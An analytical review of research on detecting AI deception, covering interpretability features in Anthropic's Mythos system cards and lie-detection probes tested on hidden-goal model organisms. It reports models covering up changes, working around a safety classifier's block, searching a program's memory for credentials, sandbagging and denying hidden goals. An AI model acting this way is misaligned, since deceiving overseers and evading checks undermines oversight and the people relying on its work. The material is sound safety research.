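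This doesn't make negative emotion a general warning sign of misconduct. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, vectors for feeling peaceful and relaxed made these actions more common. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. The two sets of experiments involved different models and kinds of misbehaviour, but a monitor that treated desperation as suspicious and calm as safe could miss destructive actions by a calm agent. Desperation also doesn't establish intent, because it may help to explain why a model cheated but doesn't show whether the model recognised that it was cheating.

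### What a feature's label can establish

Anthropic concludes from its evidence that earlier versions of Mythos Preview were "aware their actions were deceptive", even when their text left this unclear. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly concludes that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. These claims depend partly on whether the features are labelled correctly, and some of the Mythos Preview episodes give reason for caution.

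In one of them, a bug in the training environment had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied the files instead. That was a valid solution, but a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered it. Anthropic interprets this as the model treating the missing tool as an implied restriction and ignoring that restriction. Alternatively, the feature may respond to any improvised workaround, and its label may be too dramatic.

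In another episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then wrote a version that would let the user supply the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. Yet the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its solution legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the fact that the model was getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

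This matters for the other episodes too. A probe that responds only to suspicious words would not have responded to that script, which contained none, but a feature can respond to a topic that no word mentions. Code that gets around a security check is about evasion whoever writes or reviews it, so a feature may respond to it for that reason alone. When Anthropic used features to search its training transcripts, it had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

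Researchers can test what a feature does by changing its activity, but the effects may not follow simply from its label. In a third episode, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched a running program's memory for them. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Strongly amplifying this feature made the model search less, often because it stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered that method. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and its negative associations. It found no clear evidence that the model knew the search was explicitly wrong.

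The way Anthropic selected some of the episodes weakens the evidence further. It searched the training transcripts using features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, and flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. Researchers then reviewed the most worrying groups. The episode with the emptied files came from this search. It was selected because of its high reading for guilt, so that reading cannot also confirm what happened. Researchers seem to have found the two cover-ups through the model's behaviour, so the features are better evidence there. But they already knew what the model had done when they chose which of its many active features to report.

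Anthropic also does not report how often the same features are active in comparable sessions where nothing went wrong. If a feature passed the top-1% threshold in 1% of ordinary Claude Code sessions, and cover-ups occurred once in a million sessions, it would flag about 10,000 ordinary sessions for every cover-up, even if it detected every cover-up. The feature could still help interpret a session that was already suspicious, but how much it helps depends on how often it is active when a model does the same thing innocently.

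Researchers could measure this with matched sessions. In one, the model would have permission to write a script that removes its own changes, and in another it would review such a script for somebody else. Someone who didn't know which session was which would compare the features. If the concealment feature was as active in the authorised sessions as in the real cover-up, its activity would be evidence of the kind of code involved and not of an intention to hide the changes.

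## Identical denials from models with and without a hidden goal

When a model denies having a hidden goal, a reader can't tell from the denial alone whether it is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether such lies can be detected from the model's activations. In October 2026 they reported comparing two model organisms that both denied having the same goal, though only one had it. A probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At one threshold it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest answers.

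Two models can write the same words with different activations, and a probe can sometimes detect the difference. This main lesson applies to code too, but the method applies less well because code contains no claims. Someone has to ask the model about its code and run the probe on the answer. A lie in that answer would suggest that the model withheld information about its work, but it would not establish why the model wrote the code that way.

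Most of the hidden goals in these experiments also have nothing to do with programming. The goal closest to sabotage is to deliberately get mathematics questions wrong, and the probes did worst on the model with that goal.

### Models that believe what they deny

Testing a lie detector requires real lies, which are harder to produce than they seem. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms used in earlier research, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One group had been trained to do badly on tests, and its makers had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", or underperforming on purpose.

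Many of the earlier model organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose descriptions of its own behaviour are unreliable. When asked about four hidden traits it did not have, such as inventing citations, the ordinary Llama model falsely reported having them in 17.5–20% of its answers. Two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5% of theirs.

How a model learns to fail may also affect what a probe can find. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a set of earlier lab notes from the UK AI Security Institute by Kissane, Black and colleagues, describes sandbagging models trained on two kinds of wrong answer. Some copied the answers of a model instructed to do badly, and others copied the honest answers of a much weaker model. Probes worked well on a backdoored model of the first kind but less well on those that imitated the weaker model. The researchers suspected that only the deliberate mistakes had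 taught a model to activate something like deception. If so, two models could give the same wrong answer while only one represented it as a deliberate failure.

For their own tests, Cooney and colleagues wanted models that demonstrably knew what they were hiding. They designed seven types of model organism and trained them on two versions of Qwen, which produced 13 usable models. Four types have hidden habits, such as inventing citations or flattering Anthropic researchers. One type secretly assumes the user is a woman, and another assumes the user is a man. The last answers mathematics questions incorrectly in English but correctly in other languages.

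To make each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour and recorded the original model's answers to about 2,000 questions under those instructions. After another model made small corrections, they removed the instructions and fine-tuned the original model on the answers, including its written reasoning. When asked about its secret, a finished model typically acknowledges it in its reasoning and denies it in its reply.

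The organisms might have only learned to recite that reasoning, so the researchers also looked for the belief in tasks where nobody asked about it. They had the gender organisms translate "I went to the bakery" into French, which requires a choice between *allé* for a man and *allée* for a woman. In 60% of such tasks, the organisms built on the older Qwen model used the gender they had been trained to assume. Those built on the newer one did so in 78%. An earlier organism, trained by another team to treat the user as a woman, had assumed a man in 23% of cases. On 94% of unfamiliar problems, including some disguised as job interview puzzles, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming.

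These tests are good evidence that training taught the model more than a set reply. They show that the information affects the model's work in other conversations, but they can't show that it is active in the conversation where the model denies having it.

### Verifying a belief is already lie detection

Researchers can label a denial a lie only if they can show that the model believes the opposite, and any method that can show this is already a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues describe this as a form of circularity. A test set can contain only lies that some method has exposed, so a new detector's score on it is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch lies that no existing method can find.

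Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the truth in 60 of them. Researchers who rely on the reasoning will keep those 60 and discard the rest. A detector that catches 54 of the 60 appears to have a recall of 90%, but its recall on all 100 could be from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 40 it catches. The lower end is more likely if those 40 were harder to verify because the model barely represented the truth while telling them. In practice, some of the discarded statements may not have been lies at all.

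Cooney and colleagues discuss other sources of evidence, but each has a weakness. A model's behaviour in another setting may reflect a belief that it holds only there. Its activations could reveal a belief it never expresses, but the tools for reading them are not yet reliable enough to settle the matter. Researchers can also infer that a model believes a fact because it seems to need that fact to do well in training, but it may have learned a simpler rule that gives the same answers.

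### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on the organisms and on prompted lies, in which a model is told or given an incentive to answer a trivia question falsely. The first is Apollo's probe, rebuilt with the threshold error corrected. The second, the new Did-You-Lie probe, uses the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when asked whether it lied in its last message. The third uses the pattern of probabilities that the model gives to each answer on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after the suspected lie. The table gives median results for these three.

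| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Measured by balanced accuracy, Apollo's probe was barely better than guessing (0.5) on trained lies. It still tended to score lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), but its threshold was in the wrong place. The researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and these models' answers were evidently too different from ordinary chat for it to work well.

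The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, acted as a judge. It read the whole transcript, including the model's reasoning, and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had kept only lies in which the reasoning showed what the model believed, so the judge often read something close to a confession. They acknowledge that this selection favoured the judge. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal its belief would be a much harder test.

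Fine-tuning was not the only cause of the lower scores. The researchers also gave an ordinary Qwen model the instructions for the gender secret without fine-tuning it. Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions were close to chance on this model's denials, which suggests that they don't work on this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline on the trained version.

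### The same organisms with larger probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues retested the seven organisms built on the newer Qwen model and added one of their own. They trained their probes mostly on other models' transcripts in which a statement contradicted earlier text. Their main probe combines activations from six layers and every token of the last question and answer.

They asked each model organism about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, then compared the false denials with the honest ones. Like Cooney and colleagues, they kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the goal, but they removed that reasoning before running the probe. They then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how the probe's score differed between the answers "Yes" and "No".

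| What the organism secretly does | Probe's AUROC | Self-report's AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
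| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Gets mathematics wrong in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
| Recommends one company to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

Testing each model against its own honest denials gave an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms. When two models answer the same question, a probe might separate them because one model's scores are generally higher. Comparing a model with itself rules that out, but the questions then differ in subject.

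The self-report column comes from a much simpler method. After the same question about truthfulness, the researchers measured how much more probable the model made "No" than "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe, so on these denials, reading the activations gained little over reading the model's answer probabilities. This result is consistent with the same-text argument, which applies only to checks whose whole input is the finished text. Two models that wrote the same denial can still respond differently to a new question. But the result weakens the case for using a probe, at least when the developer lets an auditor see those probabilities.

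### Beliefs that nobody planted

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that don't depend on a planted goal. In one test, they asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then asked it again with a note saying that the answer key marked a different option. Sometimes the model argued for the marked option without mentioning the key. The researchers next asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, filled in "Yes" as its reply, and ran the probe.

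The main probe flagged 53–97% of these lies on all but the two smallest models, with a false-positive rate between 0 and 7%. The model's self-report separated lies from honest answers almost as well on most of the larger models. But the note about the key is in the transcript, and a reader who knows the subject can see that the model followed it and gave a wrong answer. The test is therefore evidence that the probes respond to what a model believes, but it does not require them to distinguish identical texts.

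The other test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. A Claude model rated how deceptive each answer was, and the researchers used only the most deceptive and most truthful answers. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The AUROC for self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models, so the probes did improve on self-report on this test.

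The result probably overstates how well the probes would do on ordinary answers, because the selection left out 81–92% of each model's responses. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two questions, so the subject matter may have helped the probes. Another model could also sort the answers by reading them, so an auditor with independent knowledge would not need activations. Activations are most useful to an auditor whose only available models share the same censorship.

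### The mathematics organism

The main probe caught only 5% of the mathematics organism's lies at a 2% false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was mostly right and that the model did not fully believe it had the goal when it denied having it. They noticed that this organism tends to reason that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas the other organisms reason more directly about what they do or know. They speculate that this difference may have confused the probe.

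They then tried an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing its text. It also did worst on the mathematics organism, with an AUROC of 0.80, and it caught 6% of the lies. The fact that both methods did worst on the same organism is some evidence that the signal was weak there. But both read the same activations, so they could also both have missed a stronger signal.

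In the last experiment, the organism answered a mathematics question in its usual way before being asked about its goal. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the example made the model aware of its goal, and that their probes can detect all eight organisms' lies in at least some settings.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment also introduced a visible difference in the text, because the lies now followed a deliberately wrong answer while the honest denials followed ordinary work. The probe may have responded partly to the wrong answer and not only to the denial. Testing the probe on an equally wrong answer that an organism gave by honest mistake would help separate the two.

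The explanation also brings back the circularity. The researchers had labelled these denials as lies because the model's reasoning mentioned the goal. If a weak probe score is evidence that the model didn't believe its own reasoning, then the label was doubtful and the probe may not have failed. But a researcher could explain away any missed lie this way. The claim needs evidence of belief that doesn't come from activations, such as how often the organism uses its secret in unrelated tasks. By that measure, this organism looked the most convinced of all, since it reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar problems.

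### Whether the two studies conflict

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues call their probes highly effective in the same setting. They differ partly because they emphasise different measures. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 depends on one threshold, while an AUROC of 0.91 summarises performance across all thresholds.

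On the seven organisms the studies share, the larger probe's median recall was 37% at a 2% false-positive rate. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, close to the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The comparison is rough because a looser threshold would give the larger probe a higher figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold on the organism's own honest denials, which is easier than setting it on ordinary chat.

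The larger probe also improved on the Did-You-Lie probe, with a median AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.75. Part of the gain came from using more of the activations, since probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on a single layer had medians of only 0.74–0.86. The studies also differed in their training data, questions and honest examples, and nobody has separated those effects. In this comparison, the larger probe processed the denial with the reasoning still in place, so it shared some of the judge's advantage. Even so, it did slightly worse than the Did-You-Lie probe on the mathematics organism.

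The two conclusions are compatible if we ask what an auditor could claim. Cooney and colleagues' example of such a claim is that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a certain dangerous goal. Suppose the auditor starts with an estimate of 10% and uses a detector with the larger probe's median performance over all eight organisms, which is 40% recall with 2% false positives. A flagged denial would raise the estimate to about 69%, but an unflagged one would lower it only to about 6%, because the detector misses most lies. Repeating the question would help less than it seems to, since a detector that misses a lie once is likely to miss it again.

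### One model, two kinds of customer

The most revealing organism is the one Hollinsworth and colleagues built themselves. Its instructions state whether the customer is on the enterprise or free tier. When enterprise customers ask about graphics processors, it steers them towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents them out, but it behaves like the original model with free customers. In validation tests, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free ones. It told both groups that it had no such goal.

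The probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate. It flagged 2% of the denials about Bird Labs that free customers received, no more than it flagged among honest answers in general. The weights and questions were the same in both cases. Only one line of the instructions differed, and a reader would have no reason to think it mattered.

This is the best evidence in either study that a probe can track a model's current state when the reply doesn't reveal it. It also exposes a serious problem with using a probe to approve a model, because an auditor who poses as a free customer and asks about hidden goals will find nothing suspicious, although the same model will mislead the next enterprise customer. The denials about Bird Labs scored somewhat higher than other honest denials, with an AUROC of 0.745. The difference may be a faint trace of the goal or just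 a reaction to the subject, and it was too small to raise an alarm.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free tier activates a different persona, which in a sense believes that it has no hidden goal. von Klinski and colleagues call belief murky in language models, because one model can play characters with very different beliefs and may switch between them gradually during a conversation. The truth of the free-tier denial then depends on whether "you" means the assistant in that conversation or the model in all conversations. The probe responds to the assistant, although auditors usually want to know about the model.

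### What the model represents at that moment

A better probe for lies would not solve two problems. A probe can detect only what the model represents when someone reads its activations, so a goal that is inactive then may leave nothing to detect. Cooney and colleagues also point out that a model may pursue a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly.

For code, this means that it matters when and in what context the question is asked. Suppose a model weakens programs for only one customer. If an engineer asks about sabotage in a new conversation that never mentions that customer, an honest-looking denial may be honest in the same limited sense as the one given to free users. It would be a better test to ask right after the model writes the customer's code, while the task is still in its context. Even then, a model that planted a flaw out of a trained habit might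 not represent the flaw as something to hide.

An honest model can also be mistaken for a saboteur. In another part of *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Taylor, Black and Bloom report that their probes sometimes raised an alarm when an honest model, after many failed attempts, wrote code that it knew was probably wrong. The probes may have correctly detected that the model recognised a fault, but an engineer who took the alarm as a sign of sabotage would have misjudged the model's purpose.

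Training a model against such a lie detector may also change what the detector's later readings mean. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that this training can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.
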